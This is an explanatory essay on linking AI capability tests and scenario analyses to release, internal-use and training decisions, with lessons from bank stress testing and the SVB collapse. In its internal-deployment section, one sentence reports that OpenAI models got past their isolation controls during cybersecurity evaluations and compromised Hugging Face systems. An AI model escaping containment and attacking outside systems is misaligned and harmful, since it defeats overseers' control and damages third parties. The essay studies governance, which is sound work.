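# Tying scenario and stress test results to AI release and scaling decisions

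## What it means for a test result to bind a decision

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for dangerous abilities, and some also work through how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The results go to the people who decide whether to release a model, hold it back or train a larger one, but how much they constrain those decisions varies widely. A result binds a decision when someone has settled in advance what must follow from it, and when anyone who ignores it faces consequences or at least does so visibly. Bank regulation has gone furthest with this. US regulators use a formula to set part of a large bank's required capital from its stress test result. AI developers rely mainly on promises they wrote themselves.

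### Scenarios, stress tests and capability evaluations

In a scenario analysis, people work through a described course of events to see what harm would follow and which defences would hold. A developer's staff might imagine an employee who takes a bribe to copy a model's weights, the file of numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable computers can run. They would work out which systems the employee could reach, which alarm would go off, and what the buyer could do with the file. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommended that AI companies do this for catastrophic risks, with scenarios set anywhere from a few months to several years ahead. It also noted a weakness in the method, which gives no guidance on which driving forces to combine, so the results depend a lot on who takes part.

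A stress test adds a measurement. *Stress testing* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, defines an adverse scenario as severe but plausible conditions, much worse than the baseline. It also defines a hurdle rate, the level of capital that supervisors or managers will accept after the losses. For example, a bank supposes that unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third, calculates its losses, and compares its remaining capital with the hurdle rate. An AI developer could pay fifty skilled attackers to spend two weeks trying to get weapons advice out of a model, and count how many succeed before the monitoring team closes their accounts. If three succeed, the result is hard to interpret unless someone set a limit beforehand.

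A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. For example, an analyst might suppose that a model's weights have turned up on a criminal group's server, then work out which stolen passwords and which alarms that failed to go off would have allowed the theft. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarises the question as "what scenario breaks us". It says the method is most useful when the analyst cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which it considers the usual situation with AI agents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that takes a similar approach. The developer begins with catastrophic outcomes, writes threat scenarios that lead to each, and identifies the model abilities an attacker would need. A full reverse stress test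 would also examine the developer's own defences and work out which of them would have to fail together.

A capability evaluation measures something narrower, namely what a model can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes three common kinds:

- A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe enough.
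- A bottleneck assessment tests for one skill that experts think stands between a novice and serious harm, such as laboratory technique.
- A threat simulation has novices attempt a harmless imitation of a long stretch of an attack, some with the model and some without, and compares their success rates.

Threat simulation comes close to a stress test, but its result is still a count of tasks completed. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object to treating such numbers as measures of risk. They argue that a capability is a source of risk, and that a capability score is one input to a risk model. The model's output has to be in units of harm and likelihood, which requires adding information about who would attack, what they would target and by what route.

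The objection has less force when the score is low. If a model cannot answer basic biology questions, we can conclude without an elaborate scenario that it will make a poor adviser on bioweapons. But Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points out that easy tests stop being reassuring as models improve, because passing one is evidence of neither safety nor danger. He proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run within a year or so. In one example, the model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passes might still add little real-world danger, but no practical test could then show this, so the developer should arguably act as if the danger were real. Whether to assume danger when no test can rule it out is a choice the developer can make before seeing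 any result.

### The decisions a result could bind

Public discussion tends to centre on release. A developer in fact faces a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Continuing a training run. Developers can test a partly trained model and stop, slow down or add protection.
2. Using the model internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define this as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it.
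3. Giving outsiders limited access, for instance to a few security firms.
4. General release, through an app or a paid interface that the developer can still monitor and switch off.
5. Publishing the weights, which nobody can undo. Anyone who downloads them can train away the model's refusals.
6. Starting the next, larger run.

With this many options, a bad result need not rule out release entirely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that different levels of risk may warrant different release strategies, such as gradual release or gated access. Anthropic chose gated access in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. The company gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to make the model generally available.

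A rule that covers only general release doesn't cover the internal use that comes before it, which can last for months. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it publicly. Models in this phase often run with fewer safeguards than the public version and with access to the company's code and training systems. They can also harm outsiders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

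Some models may never be considered for release. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, since competitors would benefit. A release rule would never apply to a model kept in-house, however dangerous it was. The company would still be using the model to help build its successor, which is why Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment.

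Developers sometimes act earlier. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on its then-unreleased model Astra to add stricter safeguards after finding that the model was much better at cybersecurity tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

The earlier decisions are hard to bind because they lack a date. A release happens at a definite time, but staff retrain an internal model and connect it to new systems all the time. Kwon and Casper find that the California and New York laws on frontier AI address internal use, but leave the key word "extensively" undefined and do not specify which changes to a system require a new disclosure. Delaney and colleagues want a new risk report whenever a developer puts a "substantially more capable or riskier" model to internal use, but somebody still has to decide what counts as substantial. A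 designer can partly solve this by specifying when a test is due, such as after a set amount of computing power has been used or when a model first gets permission to launch training runs.

### Four degrees of binding

A test result binds a decision most loosely when it is only advice, which a board should read and discuss but need not act on. The Basel Committee wants stress test results to reach a bank's board and to "inform" its risk limits, capital planning and, where appropriate, approval of new products. The Frontier Model Forum uses the same verb for capability assessments.

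The next step up is a duty to respond to the result in writing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that some regulatory frameworks require a developer to explain, in a report on the model, why it is going ahead with deployment. The developer can still proceed, but others can later compare its stated reasons with what happened. Unless someone has the power to reject those reasons, even bad ones satisfy the duty.

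A default action with an override reverses what happens when nobody acts. In the earlier example of the fifty attackers, a developer could adopt the rule that if more than one succeeds, the release goes on hold unless the chief executive signs an override and sends the reasons to the board. The release can still go ahead, but one named person must take responsibility for that choice, and if management is distracted or divided, the hold stays in place.

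An automatic consequence needs no further decision from anyone, and the bank capital formula comes close to this. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for AI policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones" and relax if progress slows. A company's engineers could configure its computing cluster so that the next large training run cannot start without a code, which an outside tester provides only after the current model has passed.

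All four degrees describe the step from a result to an action. The earlier step, from raw evidence to an agreed result, can stay loose even when the rule that follows is strict. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the Critical cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said "we now believe" the model did. OpenAI itself decided when its evidence was good enough to trigger its own requirements.

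Tighter binding is also not always better. Bengio and colleagues warn that current evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model may do better with different prompts or further training. An automatic rule built on such a test would let some dangerous models pass, and no one would be responsible for catching the error. Where the measurement is weak, a wide safety margin and a default hold with a named person in charge of it are probably better.

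### If-then commitments

The AI field's main attempt to bind decisions to test results is the if-then commitment. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, set it out in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also commits to delaying deployment, development or both if the mitigations are not ready in time. Karnofsky credits the term to an earlier paper, and Bengio and colleagues had already urged companies to publish "if-then" commitments tied to red-line capabilities.

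The primer works through the example of a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky has in mind a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice, that means pausing further development once warning signs appear. Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that the capability is near, because the tests are easier than the real task.

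Part of the appeal is political. People who expect the capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, since the second group expects it to require little beyond the testing. Karnofsky acknowledges that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low, and that the format suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Early versions might also need an escape clause in case a rival outside the scheme is close to building a more capable model.

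Some later descriptions are milder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines if-then commitments as protocols that trigger specific responses at predefined capability thresholds. In its example, the developer adds security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The example does not include delay, the more burdensome half of Karnofsky's formula.

### The six parts of a link

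Any link between a test and a decision has six parts, whether in a bank or an AI company. The weapons case from the primer specifies four of them.

| Part | Meaning | In the weapons case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario | The course of events that the test stands for | A novice makes and releases a weapon with the model as adviser |
| Finding | What the test shows | How often novices with the model succeed at comparable safe tasks, against a group without it |
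| Trigger | The finding, fixed in advance, that requires action | A substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent |
| Action | What must happen or stop, and until when | Reliable safeguards and secure storage; otherwise no deployment and no storage |
| Decider | Who declares the trigger met, and who may override it | Open |
| Outside check | Who beyond the developer can confirm the finding and the action | Open; Karnofsky hopes for external auditors, then regulation |

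In this arrangement, somebody uses the scenario to choose the threshold, and from then on the developer tests only for the capability. If the scenario was wrong or has gone out of date, the threshold will be wrong too, and testing will not reveal the error, however careful it is. Karnofsky observes in a later paper that companies had published their thresholds without explaining how they arrived at them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given threshold marks the point where serious harm becomes likely.

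How tightly the commitment binds depends on the two open rows. If the developer interprets its own test results and judges its own safeguards, the commitment may amount to advice, even though "must be in place" sounds automatic. Bank risk managers call their standard for the outside check "effective challenge." As *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes it, the challengers must be skilled enough to spot a flaw, have a reason to look for one, and have enough influence that reporting it leads to change. An outside evaluator who gets three weeks with a model and the right to publish a report may well meet the first two requirements, but influence would take something more, such as a rule that the release cannot go ahead until the evaluator signs off.

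## Why scenario results often change no decision

By 2007 large banks routinely ran stress tests, and regulators required some of the tests. The results rarely changed what the banks bought or how much they borrowed. Supervisors spent much of 2008 and 2009 working out why, and most of the reasons they found had to do with people and incentives more than finance.

### Banks before 2008

*Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009) describes a seminar held a few years earlier, where the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the UK regulator, asked a group of bankers which stresses they routinely tested. The stresses were very mild. Haldane, the Bank's executive director for financial stability when he wrote the paper, could think of respectable reasons, such as people forgetting old disasters and the difficulty of modelling how one bank's trouble spreads to others.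 One banker gave a simpler reason. Nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management, because in a shock that bad the staff would very likely lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs whether or not they had predicted it, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

After the crisis began, the authorities asked banks to run a scenario much like it. Some replied that they ran such tests once a year for their regulatory filings and that a new one would take months. Haldane concluded that banks were using stress tests to manage their regulators, which he called "regulatory camouflage."

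The regulators' requirements were also easy to satisfy. The FSA asked banks to simulate a one-in-25-year stress. In 2007, the UK economy's worst annual result in the previous 25 years was a fall of 1.4 percent. Haldane calculated from records going back to 1857 that the average one-in-25-year fall was 3.8 percent. A bank that looked only at recent data could therefore meet the requirement by simulating a recession less than half as deep.

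The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) reports that when staff proposed extreme scenarios, boards and senior managers often called them implausible. The scenarios that banks did run as "severe" typically produced losses of no more than one quarter's earnings. At some banks, the risk department ran the tests with little contact with the business areas, which often didn't believe the results. In the Committee's example, retail lenders at some banks were already cutting their exposure to US subprime mortgages while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by the same loans. A test that covered the whole bank would have brought the two groups together.

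CEBS, then the joint committee of European bank supervisors, also reported that stress testing often seemed poorly integrated into senior managers' decisions. The Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of bank supervisors from seven countries, blamed arrangements that gave risk takers status and influence at the expense of independent risk managers in its *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009). The group had also asked twenty global firms to grade their own practices against published recommendations. The firms mostly reported full or partial compliance, but the supervisors found the grades too generous.

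Some banks did use their tests. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) compared eleven large firms and found that those with fewer problems shared information better across the firm and made more use of scenario analysis. The Basel Committee found that senior managers at the more successful banks took an active interest in the tests and used the results in strategic decisions. These findings are weak evidence that the tests themselves helped, because the sample was small, the 2008 comparison ended before the worst of the crisis, and a well-run bank probably does many other things well.

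The remedies that followed were fairly weak. The Basel Committee's first principle was that stress tests should be "actionable" and affect decisions at the appropriate level of management. Haldane wanted the authorities to supply common scenarios and banks to take the results to their risk committees. Executives would periodically have to explain how they intended to respond, and regulators would consider the results when setting capital and liquidity buffers. Under both proposals, managers would have to pay attention to a bad result and perhaps answer for it, but neither specified in advance what a given result would require. US regulators later specified this with the stress capital buffer.

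### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 even though it had written limits, regular tests and, by the end, a legal requirement attached to one of them. The bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and its parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, about 94 percent of the group's deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

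One of its tests measured that danger directly. Analysts calculated the present value of the bank's assets minus that of its liabilities, then recalculated it as if rates had jumped. The result depends heavily on how long depositors are assumed to stay. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds with a duration of five years and $90 billion of deposits with an assumed duration of one year. A one-point rise in rates cuts the value of the bonds by about 5 percent, or $5 billion, and the value of what the bank owes by $0.9 billion, which leaves a net loss of $4.1 billion. If the analysts instead assume a deposit duration of four years for the same bonds and customers, the liabilities fall by $3.6 billion and the loss shrinks to $1.4 billion.

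A second test measured whether the bank could raise enough cash to cover hypothetical withdrawals by depositors over 30 and 90 days. From 1 July 2022, federal rules required the bank to hold a buffer of easily sold assets based on the 30-day result. The table shows both tests over time, using the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review and a longer chapter, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

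| When | What the tests showed | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 onwards | Interest-rate risk exceeded the bank's own limit, on and off | Staff told the board's risk committee; the review found no evidence that the full board knew |
| March to July 2022 | Long-term interest-rate risk was growing | Management removed the hedges that protected income against rising rates |
| April 2022 | Interest-rate risk was over the limit | Management assumed a longer duration for deposits, which reduced the measured risk for a time |
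| July 2022 | The bank began failing its liquidity test under the new rule | Management planned to arrange more borrowing capacity by the end of the year |
| August and September 2022 | Shortfalls reached about $18 billion at 30 days and $23 billion at 90 days | Supervisors left their view of the bank's liquidity risk largely unchanged |
| October 2022 | Large shortfalls continued | Management adopted new assumptions that cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion |
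| November 2022 | Deposits had been falling for months | The board received its first substantive report on the trend |

The legal requirement failed because management and supervisors both called the 30-day shortfall "operational." They reasoned that the bank owned plenty of bonds and just hadn't yet arranged ways to turn enough of them into cash. The Federal Reserve later concluded that the shortfall violated the rule and that supervisors should have ordered the bank to fix it immediately. Instead, supervisors spent more than seven months preparing a milder enforcement agreement covering this and other weaknesses, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

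The October change is harder to judge because the Federal Reserve could not establish what management intended, and management was also taking real steps, such as borrowing more from the Federal Home Loan Banks. Supervisors knew about the new assumptions and planned to examine them in 2023. But changing an assumption cost almost nothing, while selling bonds would have meant booking losses and holding on to deposits would have meant paying customers more. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk. Bloomberg Law found that the bank had also dropped its long-term interest-rate measure from the annual report it issued 14 days before the collapse.

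The bank might have failed even if it had used its tests honestly. Supervisors questioned its assumption that many depositors would wait at least a month before leaving, but correcting this added only $27 billion to projected 30-day withdrawals in the worst case. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March alone, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. A stress test by the central bank would not have helped much either. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that the bank had never undergone one, and that the 2022 severe scenario assumed falling interest rates.

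Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that the bank's condition was obvious from ordinary regulatory reports, without any stress test. He may well be right. If so, a better test would have told managers and supervisors little that they couldn't already have known, and the problem was that nothing forced them to act on what the reports showed.

### Exercises that set no requirement

Regulators sometimes deliberately attach no consequence to the results. In 2021 and 2022 the Bank of England ran an exploratory climate exercise in which the largest UK banks and insurers estimated their losses over thirty years under three scenarios: early action on emissions, late action, and no further action. The Bank announced beforehand that it would not use the results to set capital requirements. In 2023 the Federal Reserve ran a pilot with six of the largest US banks, covering storm damage to property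 and a shift away from fossil fuels. The pilot also had no effect on capital, and the published summary gave no results for individual banks. It showed that the banks lacked basic information, including details of the buildings they had lent against and how far those buildings were insured.

The case for such exercises is that people are more candid when the results have no consequences. A bank that expects a bad result to raise its capital requirement has a reason to pick the milder of two defensible assumptions and to hide how little it knows about its borrowers' buildings. Silicon Valley Bank adopted milder assumptions within four months of the buffer rule taking effect. The banker at Haldane's seminar admitted that nobody wanted severe results, but his employer had nothing at stake in that meeting. He would hardly have written the same thing in a regulatory filing.

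The same seminar shows that candour can achieve little by itself. The officials were aghast, but the banks were still running mild tests when the crisis began. An exploratory exercise also gives firms less reason to put good people on the work, and they may still hold back if they suspect a binding version will follow. It is probably most useful early on, when nobody yet knows which scenarios matter or what data a serious test would need.

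Reverse stress tests come closer to requiring action. An industry group recommended them in August 2008, and Haldane backed an FSA proposal that banks should test their balance sheets "to destruction." The UK rule that followed, now in the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook, has these requirements:

- The firm must identify circumstances that would make its business plan unviable, and assess how likely they are.
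- If this reveals a risk of failure that is unacceptably high against the firm's own risk appetite, it must adopt effective measures to prevent or reduce that risk.
- The firm must document the test, and its senior management or governing body must review and approve the design and results at least once a year.

Similarly, under the European Banking Authority's 2018 guidelines, an institution that finds its risk of failure unacceptably high and inconsistent with its risk appetite should plan measures to prevent or reduce that risk. The plan should take into account how much time the institution would have to react. The institution should also consider whether its business model needs to change, and record the measures in the capital assessment it prepares for supervisors.

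Neither text sets a fixed amount of capital for a given result. The firm has a duty to act, but it also estimates the likelihood, sets the risk appetite and chooses the remedy. A supervisor can challenge all three, but only by disputing the firm's judgement. An AI developer that copied the UK wording would have to act if it concluded that thieves were unacceptably likely to steal its model weights. If it had never written down an acceptable likelihood, it could always conclude that the current one was acceptable.

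### Whether the same causes apply to AI developers

Five causes recur in the bank cases: managers disputed that the scenario was plausible, results came in measures that nobody could compare, tests finished too late, testers worked apart from the people making decisions, and staff had more to lose by raising the alarm than by keeping quiet. Each needs a different remedy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* sorts difficulties by whether experts lack a scientific consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations have failed to do what everyone already agrees on. More research could help where experts disagree, but it will do little for a company that knows what to do and finds it expensive.

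Disputes over whether a scenario is plausible are likely to be worse in AI than in banking. Bank boards dismissed severe recessions even though Haldane could point to 150 years of data. Nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes, and the Oxford paper notes that rapid technical change has prevented a stable consensus from forming. If-then commitments avoid part of this dispute, since sceptics can sign them too. But when a test result appears to meet the condition, a sceptic can still say that the test doesn't represent the real danger or that the evidence is only preliminary.

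AI developers' biggest disadvantage compared with banks is that they lack a common unit for measuring risk. A bank can express losses on mortgages and derivatives in dollars, add them up and compare the total with its capital. Even so, one of Silicon Valley Bank's measures of interest-rate risk showed that higher rates would raise its income, while another showed that they would destroy much of its value. The board's statement of risk appetite included only the income measure. An AI developer may have to weigh a virology test score, a count of successful attempts to get past its safeguards, and an expert's guess about theft, all against expected revenue.

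Economists have tried to adapt the banking approach. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the money it would lose, times the amount outstanding. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) replace these three factors with the probability that an AI agent takes a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and how far it spreads. Their numbers are only illustrative, and the paper describes calibration to real data as the central open problem. Their full risk measure gives the set of acceptable safeguard arrangements, not an amount of money to set aside. Extra capital can absorb almost any kind of bank loss, whereas Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under their assumptions, nothing can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible.

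People also disagree about what the calculation should include. *Open Problems* contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A developer using the general definition could decide that a release is acceptable because its profits offset the danger to outsiders. The Oxford paper prioritises the safety definition, which excludes revenue from the measurement.

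AI developers can run many automated tests in hours or days, even on a model still in training, so they have less excuse for late results than a bank that needs months to try a new scenario. Studies with human novices take much longer because someone has to recruit and supervise the participants, and outside evaluators need time and access. If these slower tests finish just before public release, the results arrive too late to affect internal use. Developers could fix much of this by scheduling the tests earlier, which requires no scientific advance.

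Separate teams may also be a problem at AI companies, but it is harder to tell how much of one, because outsiders see little of how these companies work internally. Evaluators often need help from the people who trained a model to find out what it can do, so they probably have more contact with those trainers than bank risk departments had with traders, but this contact doesn't give evaluators the authority to stop a release. The staff who measure capabilities can also be separated from those who understand attackers, and estimating risk requires the knowledge of both.

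In the Senior Supervisors Group's grading exercise, twenty firms assessed themselves in the first quarter of 2009, in the middle of a crisis. They graded themselves too generously even though they knew their supervisors would read the answers. A developer that judges its compliance with its own safety framework, with no supervisor reviewing the result, has even less reason to be strict.

Raising the alarm may be harder in an AI company than it was in a bank. Haldane's banker saw no benefit in presenting a severe result. An employee who reports that an AI model is too dangerous to release may delay a launch and immediately reduce the value of colleagues' shares, while most of the people who benefit will never know about it. No government has promised to rescue AI developers, but a catastrophe could do far more damage than any company could pay for, and outsiders would bear the rest. Companies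 do sometimes act on bad news, as OpenAI did when it paused some internal work on Astra, but in that case its leadership accepted the finding. Action is harder to secure when leaders would rather not declare that a threshold has been met.

Better measurement won't remove that incentive. Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity test showed a shortfall in dollars eight months before the bank collapsed, and the result had a legal requirement attached. But the managers who would have had to pay for a larger buffer could change the assumptions that determined its size.

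## How bank stress results become capital requirements

The Federal Reserve runs the annual stress test that helps set capital requirements for the largest US banks. It writes the scenario, runs its own models and uses a formula in federal regulations to turn each bank's result into a requirement, so the banks can't choose the assumptions as Silicon Valley Bank could in its own tests. If a bank has less capital than required, limits on its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses apply automatically.

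### From an imagined recession to a percentage

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, so it takes losses before depositors and lenders do. Regulators measure it against risk-weighted assets, which count safer assets for less. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the usual weights: zero for US Treasury securities, 50 percent for most mortgages and 100 percent for most corporate loans. The CET1 ratio is the bank's highest-quality capital, mostly shareholders' equity, divided by its risk-weighted assets. A bank with $65 billion of such capital and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 13.0 percent.

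The calculation has five steps:

1. The Federal Reserve publishes a scenario for a severe recession. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises by 5.5 points to 10 percent, house prices fall by 30 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and share prices by 58 percent.
2. Its staff run the scenario through models of losses and income, using detailed data from the banks. For banks with large trading operations, they add a sudden market shock.
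3. They project each bank's CET1 ratio over nine quarters and find the lowest point.
4. They put the fall into the formula, which gives the bank's stress capital buffer.
5. They add the buffer to the 4.5 percent minimum that every bank must meet. Eight banks whose failure would do the most damage also pay a surcharge.

The scenario should get harsher in good times. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) explains in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* that unemployment in the scenario must peak at 10 percent or more, so it has to rise further when it starts low. The rule is meant to correct for the fact that borrowers tend to look safest just before a downturn.

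Under the formula in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), a bank's stress capital buffer is the larger of:

- 2.5 percent; and
- its starting CET1 ratio, minus its lowest projected ratio, plus four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, and its projected common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio falls from 13.0 percent to 9.6 percent in the stress test, a drop of 3.4 points. The bank plans to pay $3 billion in dividends over the four quarters included in the calculation, which adds 0.6 points, so its buffer is 4.0 percent. With the 4.5 percent minimum and a surcharge of 1.5 percent, the bank needs a CET1 ratio of 10.0 percent, or $50 billion of CET1 capital.

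If the projected fall is one point worse, the buffer is 5.0 percent and the requirement is 11.0 percent, so the bank needs another $5 billion. Nobody has to decide how seriously to take the extra point. Small projected falls are an exception, because the buffer cannot go below 2.5 percent. A bank with a fall of 1.2 points and the same dividends would have a calculated buffer of 1.8 percent, which the floor raises to 2.5 percent. Its result could worsen by half a point without changing its requirement.

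Goldman Sachs had one of the larger recent changes in its capital requirement. From October 2024 it needed a CET1 ratio of 13.7 percent, which combined the minimum, a 3.0 percent surcharge and a stress capital buffer of 6.2 percent. After the 2025 test, the buffer fell to 3.4 percent and the total to 10.9 percent. A cut of that size would free $14 billion of capital at the invented bank.

### What happens to a bank that falls short

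Suppose the invented bank got the worse result and needs a ratio of 11.0 percent, but buybacks and new lending have reduced its ratio to 10.5 percent. Its shareholders and senior staff get less money, but the bank stays open and keeps its licence because it is still well above the 4.5 percent minimum.

The limits appear in *§ 217.11 Capital conservation buffer, countercyclical capital buffer amount, and GSIB surcharge* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. They depend on how much of its required buffer the bank has. In this example, the buffer is everything required above the minimum, or 6.5 points. This assumes that the countercyclical buffer, which regulators can raise when risks build up across the system, is zero. The bank has 6.0 points, about 92 percent of the required buffer.

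| Share of the required buffer that the bank has | CET1 ratio in the example | Maximum payout, as a share of eligible retained income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 100% | Above 11.0% | No limit |
| More than 75%, up to 100% | Above 9.375%, up to 11.0% | 60% |
| More than 50%, up to 75% | Above 7.75%, up to 9.375% | 40% |
| More than 25%, up to 50% | Above 6.125%, up to 7.75% | 20% |
| 25% or less | 6.125% or below | 0% |

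Eligible retained income is either the past four quarters' profit minus what the bank has already paid out or the average profit per quarter, whichever is larger. Say the bank earned $8 billion over the year and paid out $7 billion. The first amount is $1 billion and the second is $2 billion, so the bank may pay out 60 percent of $2 billion, or $1.2 billion, this quarter. That has to cover dividends, buybacks and discretionary bonuses. The bank paid out an average of $1.75 billion a quarter over the past year, so it can probably keep its dividend but will have to cut buybacks or bonuses. To escape the limit, it must raise a little more than $2.5 billion of capital or shed about $23 billion of risk-weighted assets.

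The penalty falls on the people who decide how much risk the bank takes. They can lose their bonuses if the buffer is thin, even before any shock occurs, which gives them the incentive that Haldane's banker lacked.

A bank's executives cannot approve payments above its limit, but the regulation lets the bank ask the Federal Reserve's Board for permission. The Board may agree if the payment would not endanger the bank or defeat the purpose of the rule.

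Banks can also contest the result on a fixed timetable. The Board normally tells each bank its buffer by 30 June. Within two business days, the bank must check its planned payouts against the new requirement and cut any that would break the limits. It has 15 days to ask the Board in writing to reconsider, and the Board normally replies within another 30. Final requirements are due by 31 August and take effect on 1 October. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve published every large bank's requirement except Morgan Stanley's, because Morgan Stanley had asked for a lower buffer. The Board later reduced that buffer from 5.1 to 4.3 percent, which shows that an appeal can be worth a lot of money.

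### How the link hardened between 2009 and 2020

The first US stress test came during a crisis, when investors could not tell which banks were sound and so assumed the worst about all of them. As Barr recounts, supervisors tested 19 institutions in 2009 and told ten to raise a total of $75 billion within six months. Nine raised their share privately. The Treasury stood ready to supply capital to any bank that could not, and it already held stakes in all but one of the 19.

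That backstop was important because a regulator that announces a bank is short of capital, with no way to fill the gap, may start the run it wants to prevent. Because public money was available, supervisors could publish bad results for named banks and investors could believe the good ones.

From 2011, the Federal Reserve reviewed large banks' plans for dividends and buybacks each year. It could object on quantitative grounds if a bank would be left with too little capital in the stress scenario, or on qualitative grounds if supervisors did not trust how the bank assessed its own risks. In 2014, it blocked Citigroup's plan on qualitative grounds even though the bank had passed the quantitative test.

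Banks complained that the qualitative judgements were subjective and that the exercise was separate from their ordinary capital requirements. They also disliked a costly assumption in the numerical test. According to a Federal Reserve document, supervisors assumed before 2020 that a bank in a severe recession would still make all its planned dividend payments and share buybacks, so it had to hold enough capital in advance to fund nine quarters of both.

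The stress capital buffer rule, published in the Federal Register (2020) that March, made the test result part of each bank's standing capital requirement and attached the payout limits to that requirement. The calculation now included four quarters of dividends instead of nine quarters of dividends and buybacks. In a memo reproduced by the Financial Services Forum (2025), an association of the largest US banks, Federal Reserve staff used test data from 2013 to 2019 to estimate the rule's effect. They found that average requirements would hardly change, but would rise for the largest and most complex banks and fall for the others.

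The Board also phased out qualitative objections, as a Federal Reserve (2021) rule notes, and moved its assessment of capital planning into ordinary supervision. So the link between stress results and capital requirements became more automatic but narrower. A bank that had good results but understood its own risks poorly could no longer fail the annual review, as Citigroup had. Barr thinks, in retrospect, this may have made the exercise less valuable, because the Board now considers fewer facts about each bank when it sets capital.

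### The European Central Bank leaves room for judgement

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, also uses stress results to set capital, but not through a formula. Banks calculate their own results under a common scenario and method, and the ECB's staff challenge figures that look too favourable. Supervisors then sort the banks into a few buckets by how far their CET1 ratios fall. Each bucket has a range of extra capital, and the ranges overlap.

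The team that supervises a bank picks a figure within the bank's range, or outside it in exceptional cases. If the range is 0.5 to 2 percent, a bank that has sold its riskiest loans since the test began might get 0.8 percent, while a bank with the same test result and a growing book of risky loans might get 1.7 percent. The US formula would treat both banks the same until the next test.

The resulting figure is called Pillar 2 guidance, and it is less binding than the US buffer. The ECB expects banks to meet it, but a bank that falls below it does not automatically face limits on payouts. Its supervisors ask for an explanation and decide what to do. The ECB publishes each bank's binding requirements but not individual banks' guidance, so outsiders have trouble checking whether supervisors treated similar banks consistently.

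The European method seems better suited to a measurement known to be rough, since two banks with results a tenth of a point apart may not really differ. It also depends more on supervisors' willingness to resist pressure from banks, although the bucket limits how much they can concede. A bank with a terrible result may persuade its supervisors to go to the bottom of the bucket's range, but they would have to justify an exception to go lower.

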